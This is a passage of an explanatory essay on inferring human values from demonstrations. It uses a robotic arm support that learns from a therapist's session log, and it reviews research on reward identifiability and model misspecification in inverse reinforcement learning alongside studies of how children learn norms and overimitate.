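This combines two questions, however. The first is whether the therapist values her patients' attempts, which is arguably a fact about her psychology even if her behaviour doesn't reveal it. The second is whether a robot ought to promote what she values, and that would remain open even if we knew her values perfectly. The theorem concerns the step from common to intended behaviour, while Hume's argument applies most directly to the step from intended to justified behaviour.

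Other writers focus on that later step. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considers supplying the missing premise with a general one, that machines ought to have our values. This makes the argument valid, but the paper rejects the premise, partly because research shows that most people cheat a little and a machine that did the same would cause harm. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) adds that if trainers keep bad behaviour away from the machine, its norms come from the trainers' ethical principles and not from observed human values. The same is true when an engineer deletes rushed sessions from the clinic log.

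Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, discusses the common reply that we can assume people have a utility function, a single scale on which they rank all outcomes, and use behaviour only to estimate the numbers. He argues that this does not avoid the problem, because the assumption is itself a normative commitment. It implies, for instance, that a patient's comfort, independence and recovery can always be traded against each other at some rate. Spizzirri follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that some values have no common measure. Readers who reject Berlin's view can still accept the narrower point that no number of recorded lifts would establish the exchange rate.

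### Asking the therapist

Asking the demonstrator what she wanted doesn't settle the question, because her answer is also behaviour. A complete policy includes what she would say in every situation, so the theorem covers her speech as well as her physical actions. If she says after the session, "I should have waited longer", she may mean it, or she may be saying it because her supervisor is in the room.

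Armstrong took up this problem in *Normative assumptions*, a 2017 post about regret, meaning the ordinary feeling and not the technical quantity. He defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. Since no observation can distinguish them, he treats such assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward function, not as tools for discovering a reward that exists independently of those assumptions. He proposes assuming that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about what someone wants.

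In his example, someone is randomly given either a sword or an iPhone, and says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the iPhone. Because the gift is random, the recipient does nothing to get either one, and he might say these things only because he likes saying them. If we assume that stated regret is accurate, we can conclude that he prefers the sword but, surprisingly, not that he is rational. He could want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at lying that he tells the truth.

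It helps to have more evidence, such as whether the man acts to raise or lower his chance of getting the sword. If he tries to get it and then says he is pleased, a single rational planner explains both. A perverse reading now needs a more complicated planner, one that is competent at getting swords and incompetent at lying. Once the engineer has decided to trust what the man says, a preference for simplicity starts to favour the sensible reading after several variations of the experiment, though it could not do so alone.

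Deciding how far to trust a person's expressions of regret is harder. Armstrong notes that regret expressed to a fond but formal relative who has just given the person a present means something different from regret expressed in private. To allow for this, an engineer needs a theory of when people are sincere, and the more complicated that theory becomes, the less a preference for simple explanations helps to identify the person's goal. One reader of Armstrong's post mentioned a person who regrets every choice, whose regret would reveal nothing about their preferences.

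In a follow-up with the same main title, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers training a program on statements that people have labelled as honest or dishonest. The labels are also human statements, so the program would be using some people's judgements, biases included, to correct other people's. He then asks why people agree that anchoring is a bias and not a value. If a buyer offers more after hearing a random number, most of us call it a mistake. If the buyer offers more because the seller complimented him, we are less sure, and if the exchange is on television, paying more can be quite rational. Something other than the product changed the price in each case, but we have different views about whether that influence ought to matter.

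Suppose the therapist lifts sooner when a door slams, when the patient swears at her, and when his family is watching. Most people would call the slammed door a distraction and might call the family's presence a reason. A program that makes the same distinction is using a theory of what should influence a therapist, and somebody had to supply that theory.

Looking inside the demonstrator's head might provide evidence that actions and words don't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds an excellent hand and must either call or fold against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She might want his money, or she might want to flatter him by letting him win. She calls, which fits either of these opposite goals. If she judged by the cards, she expected to win and wants the money, but if she judged by Bob's confidence, she expected to lose and wants to please him. Someone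 who could read the procedure in her head could tell which goal she had, provided its parts mean what they appear to mean. Working out what the parts mean looks easy in a computer program, where they can have labels such as "chance of winning", but the parts of a brain have no labels.

### Do a few obvious assumptions suffice?

People often agree about one another's goals, which can make the argument seem doubtful. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. Shared assumptions explain why people agree, but not as well why their judgements would be accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Therapists who trained at the same school may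 agree about why a colleague lifted early and all be wrong.

A stronger objection accepts that assumptions are necessary but denies that this is much of a problem. In the discussion below Armstrong's post, a reader described picking up a kitchen knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He argued that this one choice was enough to rule out the perverse readings of his goals, and that a modest set of similar tests would rule out most of the dangerous ones. Armstrong agreed that the extreme readings are easy to exclude, but worried about the enormous number of less extreme ones, many of them simpler than the correct reading. He argued that an engineer who provided enough examples to exclude those would in effect have written the reward function by hand. The reader was not convinced, and neither of them had measured how many assumptions would be needed.

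The answer probably depends on the task. For the arm support, assuming that therapists don't want to injure their patients would rule out the most alarming interpretations of the log. But the engineer most needs to distinguish a therapist who values completed reaches from one who values attempts but is impatient. Both are decent people with ordinary motives, so that assumption wouldn't help, and common sense is of little use in working out which one produced the log.

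Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accepted the impossibility result and asked whether a program could learn a person's planner from data if it assumed as little as possible. They first assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because in every task a rational person with one set of goals still behaves exactly like a perverse person with the opposite goals. They therefore tried two additions. In one version, the program assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. In the other, it knows the demonstrator's goals in some of the tasks, learns her planner from those, and uses it to infer her goals in the rest.

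In the clinic, the second version might involve a few sessions in which the therapists agree that only the patient's unaided attempts count. If our therapist still lifts at two seconds, the program learns that she tends to step in early and can allow for this when interpreting her ordinary sessions. The inference works only if she actually adopts the agreed aim and is equally impatient in both kinds of session. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of consistent planning strong, because people may have different biases in different tasks.

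Their experiments used simulated demonstrators with built-in biases, who moved around a grid towards rewarding locations. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But to learn a planner, the program had to represent it with a neural network that only approximates good planning, and this approximation reduced accuracy more than the learning improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that for the foreseeable future programs would need a middle ground between flexible learning and known facts about human bias. The network's poor performance is an engineering limit of 2019 and may not last, but the assumptions would be needed even with a perfect network.

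Economists face the same difficulty when they use people's choices to design taxes or subsidies that correct mistakes. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) notes that researchers in this field sometimes admit that their recommendations are sensitive to their assumptions about preferences and irrationality. But it concludes that they have failed to deal with a severe problem in inferring both from data on choices.

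More recent proposals replace the assumption of rationality with a more realistic one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that a list of known biases is only as good as current psychology, and suggests *resource rationality*, the idea that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. A therapist who decides quickly at the end of a long shift might be resource-rational even if her decision is not the best possible. The paper suggests this may avoid the problem that made simplicity fail. If it does, that will be because resource rationality is a substantive claim about how people think, and so a normative assumption with evidence behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this approach and thought it extremely difficult in practice. They also objected that explaining biases as good solutions to ancestral problems assumes that people's goals are roughly those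 of evolution.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) questions whether there is a planner and a reward to find. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, it treats rational behaviour as one of the scripts about what is appropriate that people learn from their society. It argues from Occam's razor that this account is better because it needs neither a built-in maximiser nor a separate utility function for each context. That argument is about which theory best explains behaviour, so it does not affect the theorem. If the theory is right, the therapist may lift at two seconds because therapists in her clinic do so, and not because she has a private goal that a program could recover. The engineer would then have to ask whether the clinic's script is a good one.

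## What happens when the learner is wrong about how the demonstrator chooses?

An engineer cannot identify the therapist's planner from her behaviour alone, so they have to assume one to infer her goals, and the assumption will never be exactly right. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the learner's model of how the demonstrator chooses and how the demonstrator really chooses. Some mismatches are harmless, but others can make a robot do the opposite of what the therapist would want.

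### Three models of a demonstrator

Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most programs that infer goals use one of three models. The simplest, *optimality*, assumes that the therapist always takes one of the best available actions. If she lifts the arm 999 times in the same situation and waits once, the program cannot treat the wait as a mistake, so it must conclude that lifting and waiting are equally good.

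*Boltzmann rationality* assumes that she takes better actions more often, but not always:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in situation s. Q(s, a) is the value of action a, meaning its immediate reward plus the later reward she could collect by acting perfectly from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a later reward's value by the *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly value guides her choice. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her choices become closer to optimal. A mistake is any action with less than the highest value, and when β is above 0, she makes a mistake less often the more value she would lose by it.

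*Maximum causal entropy* assumes that the therapist maximises her reward plus α times the entropy of her choices, which measures how evenly she spreads them over the options. Skalse and Abate suggest that this captures the sensible caution of people who know they make errors, such as a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with tight connections. The model agrees with Boltzmann rationality, with β = 1/α, for a single choice with no later consequences, but the two can differ when an action affects later choices. Suppose lifting ends the trial and is worth 1, while waiting leads to three equally good ways of prompting the patient, each worth 0.5. With β = 1, a Boltzmann therapist lifts 62% of the time. With α = 1, the variety of prompts adds ln 3 ≈ 1.10 to the value of waiting, so a maximum-entropy therapist lifts only 35% of the time. She usually takes the less rewarding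 action, but this isn't a mistake under the model, because variety is part of what she maximises.

### The same log with three values of β

Suppose the log shows that the therapist helps early in 80% of trials and waits in the other 20%. With two options, the Boltzmann formula makes the ratio of their probabilities equal to exp(β × difference in value). The ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so

β × (value of helping early − value of waiting) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

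The log fixes this product, but not its two factors.

| Assumed β | What this says about the therapist | Inferred advantage of helping early | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She is fairly erratic | 1.39 | Helps early |
| 10 | She notices small differences in value | 0.14 | Helps early |
| −1 | She tends to choose the worse action | −1.39 | Waits |

The usual model assumes that β is positive, which excludes the last row. Whether β is 1 or 10 makes no difference as long as the robot takes the action with the higher value. It matters once the engineer combines the inferred values with something measured on another scale. For example, clinicians might ask for a penalty of 0.5 on every early lift because it gives the patient less practice. The robot would still help early if the engineer had assumed β = 1, but would wait if she had assumed β = 10.

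### What a correct model still leaves open

Even if the engineer's model is exactly right and she has unlimited data, different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate worked out which ones do. Under Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, these reward functions can differ in only two ways.

One is *potential shaping*, which gives every situation s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For instance, the therapist might get a bonus when the patient's hand is halfway to the cup and lose it when the hand moves on. Over a whole session these changes cancel, apart from an amount that depends on where the session began, so they give her no reason to act differently.

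The other is to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose that patients who get more time start to move by themselves in half of all trials. One therapist values a wait at 1 if the patient moves and 0 if he doesn't. Another values it at 0 if he moves and 1 if he doesn't. For both, waiting is worth 0.5 on average. If lifting is worth 0.4 to each of them, they will behave identically, although one wants the patient to move and the other wants him not to.

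A robot that works with the same kind of patients can use either reward function, since both rank every possible policy in the same order. But with a patient who starts to move in 80% of trials, waiting is worth 0.8 under the first reward function and 0.2 under the second, so one robot waits and the other lifts. Skalse and Abate prove that if the probabilities of outcomes change at all, reward functions that fitted the demonstrator equally well can disagree as much as any two reward functions can. The same is true if the discount rate changes, provided that actions affect what happens next.

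A program can learn less under the optimality model, because the therapist's choices show at most which actions are best in each situation. The program cannot learn whether lifting is slightly or vastly better than waiting, or how the therapist would rank two actions that she never takes.

### Which errors each model tolerates

In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate asked how far a demonstrator can depart from each model before the program learns the wrong reward function. Their stricter standard of success requires the learned reward function to rank all policies as the true one does, and their weaker standard requires only that both functions have the same best policies.

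The optimality model tolerates no error by either standard. Boltzmann rationality meets the weaker standard, finding the best policies, for any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. A therapist who makes the right choice 80% of the time, whether the stakes are trivial or serious, doesn't fit the Boltzmann formula, but a program that assumes the formula will still learn which action is best in each situation. It will misjudge how much better that action is, which is why the stricter standard allows an error only in β. Maximum causal entropy likewise tolerates only an error in α by the stricter standard.

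These theorems concern an idealised case, with a finite number of situations and actions and enough data to reveal the whole policy. They also assume that the program has the right discount rate and the right model of the environment, meaning the probability of each outcome after each action. If either is wrong, none of the three models can guarantee even the right best policies. (For the discount rate, there is again an exception for environments where actions make no difference.)

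Skalse and Abate found in 2024 that even a slight error in the discount rate or the environment model can leave the learner with a reward function far from the true one. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically. It is small exactly when the most reward that could be lost by using one in place of the other is small relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. No error in the discount rate or the environment model is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large. In 2023 they had thought that getting either nearly right would presumably lead to nearly correct behaviour.

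A slightly impatient therapist shows how this can happen. Suppose that helping now brings her 1 point, while waiting brings 1.1 points one step later, when the patient reaches by himself. The proper discount rate is 0.92, which makes waiting worth 1.012, so waiting is better. She discounts at 0.90, so waiting seems worth only 0.99 to her and she tends to help. The engineer's program has the correct value for helping but assumes that she discounts at 0.92. Waiting must be worth 0.99 at that rate to explain her behaviour, so the program estimates the later reward as 0.99/0.92 ≈ 1.076 points instead of 1.1. The robot then plans at the proper rate but still helps early, because the program attributed her impatience to a lower reward for letting the patient reach by himself.

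The robot makes the wrong choice every time but loses only about 1% of the reward that waiting would bring. This counts as a complete failure under Skalse and Abate's measure because the loss is compared with what is at stake in the choice, and both are only 0.012 points. Their theorems also concern the worst case over all reward functions. According to the 2023 paper, some restrictions remove the problem. For example, a wrong discount rate may do no harm if only one kind of event ever earns a reward.

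Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the observed behaviour, such as those from a limited log. For any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, a tiny change in the policy can greatly change the inferred reward. However, their proof relies on demonstrators who are nearly indifferent between outcomes. If a therapist helps in 501 of 1,000 trials, not helping in two of those 501 would reverse the conclusion about what she prefers. They regard such demonstrators as unlikely, and a therapist who helps in 80% of trials is not close to indifferent.

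### Evidence that better models help

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion, though they began with a negative result. They proved that when actions vary continuously, as waiting times do, for any log there is a possible demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the program assumes but whose reward function is very different from the one it infers. Suppose the log contains a lift at 2.0137 seconds. If she had some extreme goal, and only then, she might be far more likely to lift at almost exactly that moment than the model predicts. Her behaviour departs from the model only in such narrow intervals around the recorded actions, so overall it hardly changes. Hong and colleagues consider this case too contrived to occur in practice.

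They then proved that a more natural condition rules out such cases. Roughly, as the reward for an option rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. The formal version, strong log-concavity, contains a constant c that measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the reward parameters move away from their best values. Under this condition,

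average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and about 0.69 if the therapist always helps but the model gives helping a probability of one half. A better model of the demonstrator therefore lowers the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues also derived limits on the divergence for a wrong discount rate and a wrong view of the environment, and both limits shrink to zero as the mistake does.

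These limits can be too loose to be reassuring. When the learner assumes the wrong discount rate, the divergence is at most 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (difference between the assumed and true rates), divided by [(1 − assumed rate) × (1 − true rate)]. With two actions, a largest reward of 1 and rates of 0.90 and 0.92, this limit is 10. The divergence is only 0.69 for the therapist whose choices the model predicts no better than a coin toss.

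Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators in three small grid worlds. The demonstrator could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth more, and the program had to infer how much more. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some demonstrators underestimated this chance, and others cared too little about later rewards. The program assumed that demonstrators had neither bias. In all three worlds, small differences between the assumed and actual behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward.

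Hong and colleagues repeated the test in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the program had to infer the pad's horizontal position. The results were similar for simulated players who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning. The researchers also collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. They trained a single policy to imitate all 10 and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the program a series of player models that mixed near-perfect play with this human policy in different proportions. The error in the inferred position fell as the human policy's share increased.

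This is good evidence that improving a model can help, but the test was easy. The program had only one number to infer, and each new model was closer to the known correct one. An engineer in the clinic has no record of how the therapist actually chooses that she could blend into her model, so a change that seems realistic might make the model less accurate.

Hong and colleagues also measured success differently from Skalse and Abate, using the squared error of the inference. In the example of the impatient therapist, the program inferred 1.076 points when the truth was 1.1, a squared error of less than 0.001. That is an excellent score, yet the error reverses the robot's choice. Skalse and Abate criticise the measure because it can miss such reversals. They also object that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which is rarely true in practice, and they call the condition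 of strong log-concavity opaque. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem, and that relying on their limit when it fails could lead to catastrophic errors that nobody notices.

Both results can be true, and which one matters more depends on how the robot will use the reward. If the robot works in the same conditions as the recordings and the therapist has clear preferences, a modest error in the model may do little harm. The optimistic result helps less with choosing between 2 and 8 seconds, because the options may be close in value and impatience pushes every therapist's choice in the same direction.

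### Demonstrators who are biased or still learning

Larger errors in the model can do obvious damage. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with several kinds of irrationality, in randomly generated environments and a driving task. They compared a program that knew the type of irrationality with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality (β = 10). The wrong assumption harmed inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one grid world, a demonstrator who looked at most four steps ahead went to the bottom reward because the top one was too far away to notice. A program that assumed Boltzmann rationality inferred that the bottom reward could not be much worse than the top one.

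When the program correctly modelled the demonstrator's type of irrationality, it sometimes learned more than it would have from a rational demonstrator. A therapist who always takes the best action shows only which action is best, while one who errs more often when another action is nearly as good also gives some indication of how much better the best action is.

Some researchers build a particular bias into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, studied demonstrators whose discounting is approximately hyperbolic, meaning that the value of a reward falls steeply over a short delay and more gently after that. Someone who discounts this way can change her mind just because time passes. In the morning, a therapist might plan to give each patient ten seconds to try before she lifts, but then lift after two. In all three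 standard models, each step of delay reduces value by the same proportion, so they cannot represent this reversal. A program that uses one of them has to explain the early lift some other way, perhaps by inferring that she doesn't value the patient's attempts.

A trainee therapist poses a different problem, because her behaviour changes as she gains experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied how a program can infer someone's goals by watching her while she is still learning. In one of their models, the learner's average shortfall compared with a good fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, and in the other, her behaviour gradually approaches Boltzmann rationality. They proved guarantees for some inference methods and showed that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This suggests keeping the date of each session in the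 clinic's log, since a lift in a trainee's first week is weaker evidence of her goals than one a year later.

### Teaching versus merely acting

A therapist who knows that a robot is learning from her may act differently from one who is simply treating a patient. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) calls the first kind of demonstrator pedagogic and the second literal. In the paper's example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and wants to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes she is acting literally, it should put the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. If it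 assumes she is teaching, it will be certain that grass is forbidden, which is too confident if she was in fact acting literally.

Milli and Dragan proved that a robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal person does at least as well as one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher. In their proof, a robot that expects literal behaviour does at least as well with a literal person as one that expects teaching. If the person then starts to teach, the first robot does no worse, because teaching is by definition an attempt to help it that doesn't backfire. A robot that expects teaching can do better still, but only if the person teaches in the way it expects.

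They checked this with data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people recruited online moved through grid worlds to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and earned a bonus for that person's points too. As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with literal participants than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the other robot with participants who were trying to teach, but the difference was not statistically significant.

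One reason is that people didn't all teach in the same way. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the literal participants, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. In simulations where people followed the teaching model 70% of the time, the accuracy of the robot built on that model fell to 90%, while the accuracy of the literal robot hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, since the robot built on the teaching model would still have been more accurate than the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also depart from the teaching model in ways that nobody has identified.

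Milli and Dragan show that a model that better predicts what people do can lead to worse inference, so choosing the model with the best predictions is not a reliable remedy. In a clinical version of their counterexample, three recorded actions come from therapists who value completed reaches (two lifts and one verbal prompt), and six come from therapists who value attempts (two prompts and four waits). Model A predicts exactly these proportions for each group. Model B is wrong about the second group, predicting that they prompt two thirds of the time and wait one third. Model A assigns the recorded actions four times the probability that Model B does.

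Suppose a program infers each therapist's goal from her action, and starts by assuming that the two goals are equally common. Lifts and waits are unambiguous under both models. For a prompt, Model A gives each goal a probability of one half, so the probability it assigns to the correct goals for all three prompts is 1/8, or about 0.13. Model B gives a probability of two thirds to valuing attempts, which is the correct goal for two of the three prompts, so it assigns the correct goals a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.15. Model B's error happens to compensate for the program's mistaken assumption that the goals are equally common, since twice as many of the recorded actions come from therapists who value attempts.

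An engineer who chooses the model that best predicts the therapists' next action could therefore end up with one that is worse at identifying their goals. To test how well a model infers goals, she would need sessions in which the goal is known, as in one of the designs Shah and colleagues tried, and someone other than the program would have to identify that goal.

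## How do people learn what is correct from seeing what is done?

A trainee who watches therapists at work gets much the same examples as a program that reads the clinic log, including the early lifts. Yet people do learn trades, games and languages from examples that contain mistakes. They must use something besides the examples, and both philosophers and psychologists have tried to work out what it is.

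### One set of sums, two rules

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that she should have answered 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different rule, which Kripke called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

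All her past sums fit both rules. She could reply that she learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them. But her past counting also fits an odd rule, under which the total is 5 whenever either heap has 57 or more marbles. Any further rule she cites to explain what she meant is open to the same challenge.

Kripke objected to the idea that what she means depends on what she would answer if asked, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she always forgets to carry, she will answer 115. If she means whatever rule matches her answers, then 115 is right and she has not made a mistake. To call her answer wrong, we need a standard that doesn't come from her answers.

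Demonstrations raise both problems. If no patient in the clinic log is over 80, the rule "lift after two seconds" fits the log as well as "lift after two seconds up to the age of 80, and never after that". A preference for simple rules favours the first, which probably also predicts the therapist's lifts better. But even predicting those lifts perfectly would not show which were mistakes.

Kripke's book started a long dispute about whether meaning is normative. According to *Linguistic Mistakes* (Reiland, 2021), most participants agree that some uses of a word are correct, but disagree about whether this implies anything normative. For example, it's not obvious that a comedian who gives a wrong answer to get a laugh has done anything she ought not to do.

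### Children who correct a puppet

Children learn to add without ever considering quus, possibly because they take an adult's action as an example of how a thing is done, not just as something one person did. Psychologists have tested whether children do this by looking at how they react when somebody else does the thing differently.

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught invented games to 24 three-year-olds and 24 two-year-olds. In one game, called daxing, an adult used a bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. The adult also tipped the board so the block slid in, and treated this as a mistake. A hand puppet named Max then said he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In control trials, the adult presented both actions as equally good, and Max said only that he would show the child something.

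Three-year-olds protested in explicitly normative words, such as "It does not go like this!", significantly more often when tipping the board was a mistake. The two-year-olds showed no significant difference on this measure. But when the researchers also counted commands such as "Take the stick!", children protested more in the game trials, and the effect did not differ reliably between the two ages.

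In a second study, 24 three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks, and Max then used the blocks to build something. The children often protested if he had said he wanted to play the game, but rarely if he had said he would rather build. Since his action was the same in both cases, a dislike of building can't explain the protests. Two-year-olds responded similarly with a simpler game, though without using normative words.

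The adult had introduced each of these games to the children by name. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, left out this cue in two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds. An adult took some objects out of a bag, laughed in surprise and did something arbitrary with them, such as pulling a piece of bark towards herself with a hooked branch. Some children saw her do this deliberately for their benefit. Others watched a stranger at the next table do it, either on purpose or by accident ("Oops!"). Max then got the same result in a different way. In the second experiment, the objects were junk from a rubbish bag, to remove any hint that they had a proper use. The table shows the average number of trials, out of four, in which a child protested.

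| How the adult acted | First experiment | Second experiment (junk) |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose, for the child's benefit | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| On purpose, without addressing the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| By accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In both experiments, children protested significantly more after seeing deliberate actions than after seeing accidents. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds infer "ought" from "is", a step that Hume thought needed an extra premise. The norm they inferred existed neither in the adult's mind nor in the children's culture.

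However, most children did not protest most of the time. After the stranger's deliberate action with junk, they protested in about one trial in five. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some were too shy, and note that other studies find similar rates. The researchers also counted some behaviour as protest that needn't involve a norm, such as showing Max the first action or telling the adult that Max did it differently. The two deliberate conditions did not differ significantly, but with only 16 children in each group, this is weak evidence that teaching made no difference. The actions also had no obvious purpose, and Schmidt and colleagues say that children clearly can't treat every deliberate action as a norm.

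Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) argue in *Young children's protest* that the protests in the puppet studies have more than one possible explanation. A child might object because Max surprised her, for example, or because she wants him to play her way. The control trials make a fixed preference for one action unlikely, but a child could still be surprised when Max announces one thing and does another. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so studies of games offer limited evidence about how children learn social norms. It points to children's natural play, in which they negotiate norms as they play.

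### Copying useless actions

If children assume that a deliberate action shows the right way to do something, they should sometimes copy parts that achieve nothing. A 2002 experiment seemed to show that even infants are more selective than this. Gergely, Bekkering and Király had 14-month-olds watch an adult switch on a light-box by touching it with her forehead. For some infants, the adult's hands were free. For others, she was holding a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the 13 infants who had seen her with free hands used their own heads, compared with 21% of the 14 who had seen her holding the blanket. The researchers proposed that infants looked for a reason for the adult's action. If her hands were free, she must have had some reason to use her head, whereas if she was holding a blanket, she had no choice.

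Reasoning this way would help an infant learn from demonstrations, because it separates what someone chose from what circumstances forced on her. In the clinic, the full waiting room is a constraint like the blanket, and a trainee who knew about it would be less inclined to copy the therapist's early lift.

But Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'rational imitation' in 14-month-old infants*, proposed a simpler explanation, that the blanket distracted the infants. The Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* describes their work as a replication that traced the difference to this distraction. If infants were reasoning about the adult's constraints, a longer look at her in the blanket should, if anything, have made them copy the head touch less. Moritz Daum, who led the research group, said that the results contradicted this and ruled out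 rational thinking as the reason for selective imitation at that age. The results are a good reason not to rely on the 2002 interpretation, but they don't show that older children never consider why someone acted as she did.

Older children copy some useless actions, which psychologists call *overimitation*. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, first trained children aged three to five to point out unnecessary steps, such as stroking a jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. The children then watched an adult open unfamiliar objects using some steps that visibly did nothing. They copied these steps even when the adult told them to copy only what was necessary. Earlier, Horner and Whiten had shown children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box. When the box was transparent, so that some actions were plainly useless, the chimpanzees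 skipped those actions but the children copied them.

Lyons and colleagues argue that children come to believe that the useless steps help make the object work. On this account, overimitation is a mistake about causes rather than an attempt to follow a norm, which would explain why warnings and time pressure often fail to stop it. The norm-based explanation is that children see the feather as part of how the jar is opened, whether or not it does anything. The two accounts predict different reactions to someone who skips the feather. A child who thinks it is necessary should expect that person to fail, while a child who thinks it is part of the proper procedure should object even after the jar has opened. A third possibility is that, when nobody can see into the mechanism, assuming that everything the adult did before the reward appeared was necessary may just be sensible causal learning.

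Overimitation also varies between studies and with age. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) note that children choose the most efficient method in some studies and copy bizarre, irrelevant actions in others, sometimes at the risk of missing the goal. Speidel, Zimmermann and Green (2021) found that older preschoolers overimitated more than younger ones, and suggest that younger children overimitate less because their basic cognitive abilities are more limited. So overimitation is not just a failing that children outgrow as they become more capable.

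### Why it can make sense to copy too much

A likely explanation for much of this evidence is that children expect deliberate actions, especially those with no obvious purpose, to have a right way of being done. This expectation lets them learn a convention, such as which hand should hold a fork, from a single example and without seeing a reason for it. But it also leads them to mistake a stranger's whim for a convention and copy it.

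A simple calculation shows why this can still be a good bargain. Suppose that leaving out a step that really is a convention costs a child 5 points, in scolding or confusion, and that copying a useless step costs 1 point. If p is the probability that the step is a convention, copying is better on average when 5p > 1 − p, which means whenever p is above 1/6. A child who follows this policy may copy many pointless steps and still do better than one who copies only when a convention is more likely than not. (The costs are invented, and no experiment described here measured them.)

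The balance would be different for the arm support. An unnecessary lift deprives the patient of a chance to practise, and a robot that repeats it in every session would take away many such chances. The robot would also lack some of the evidence that children use. Three-year-olds rarely treated an action as a norm after hearing "Oops!", but a log of arm positions and times doesn't record such remarks.

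### Learning correct language from imperfect speech

In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski proposes that machines should learn what is correct roughly as people learn a language. A child hears slips, false starts and mispronunciations, but learns to tell most of them from correct usage. This suggests to Demski that the child discounts examples that are probably wrong. He contrasts this with language models trained to reproduce the distribution of human text, including its mistakes.

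Three kinds of evidence help the child, all imperfect. What people commonly say is a good guide to correct usage, but it is not always correct. Competent speakers can usually label a sentence as right or wrong. They can also state rules, but these have exceptions, and native speakers follow many rules that they cannot state. Demski adds that people recognise correct usage better than they produce it, so they can notice and correct their own mistakes. A machine with this ability could in principle become better than its teachers, as some students do.

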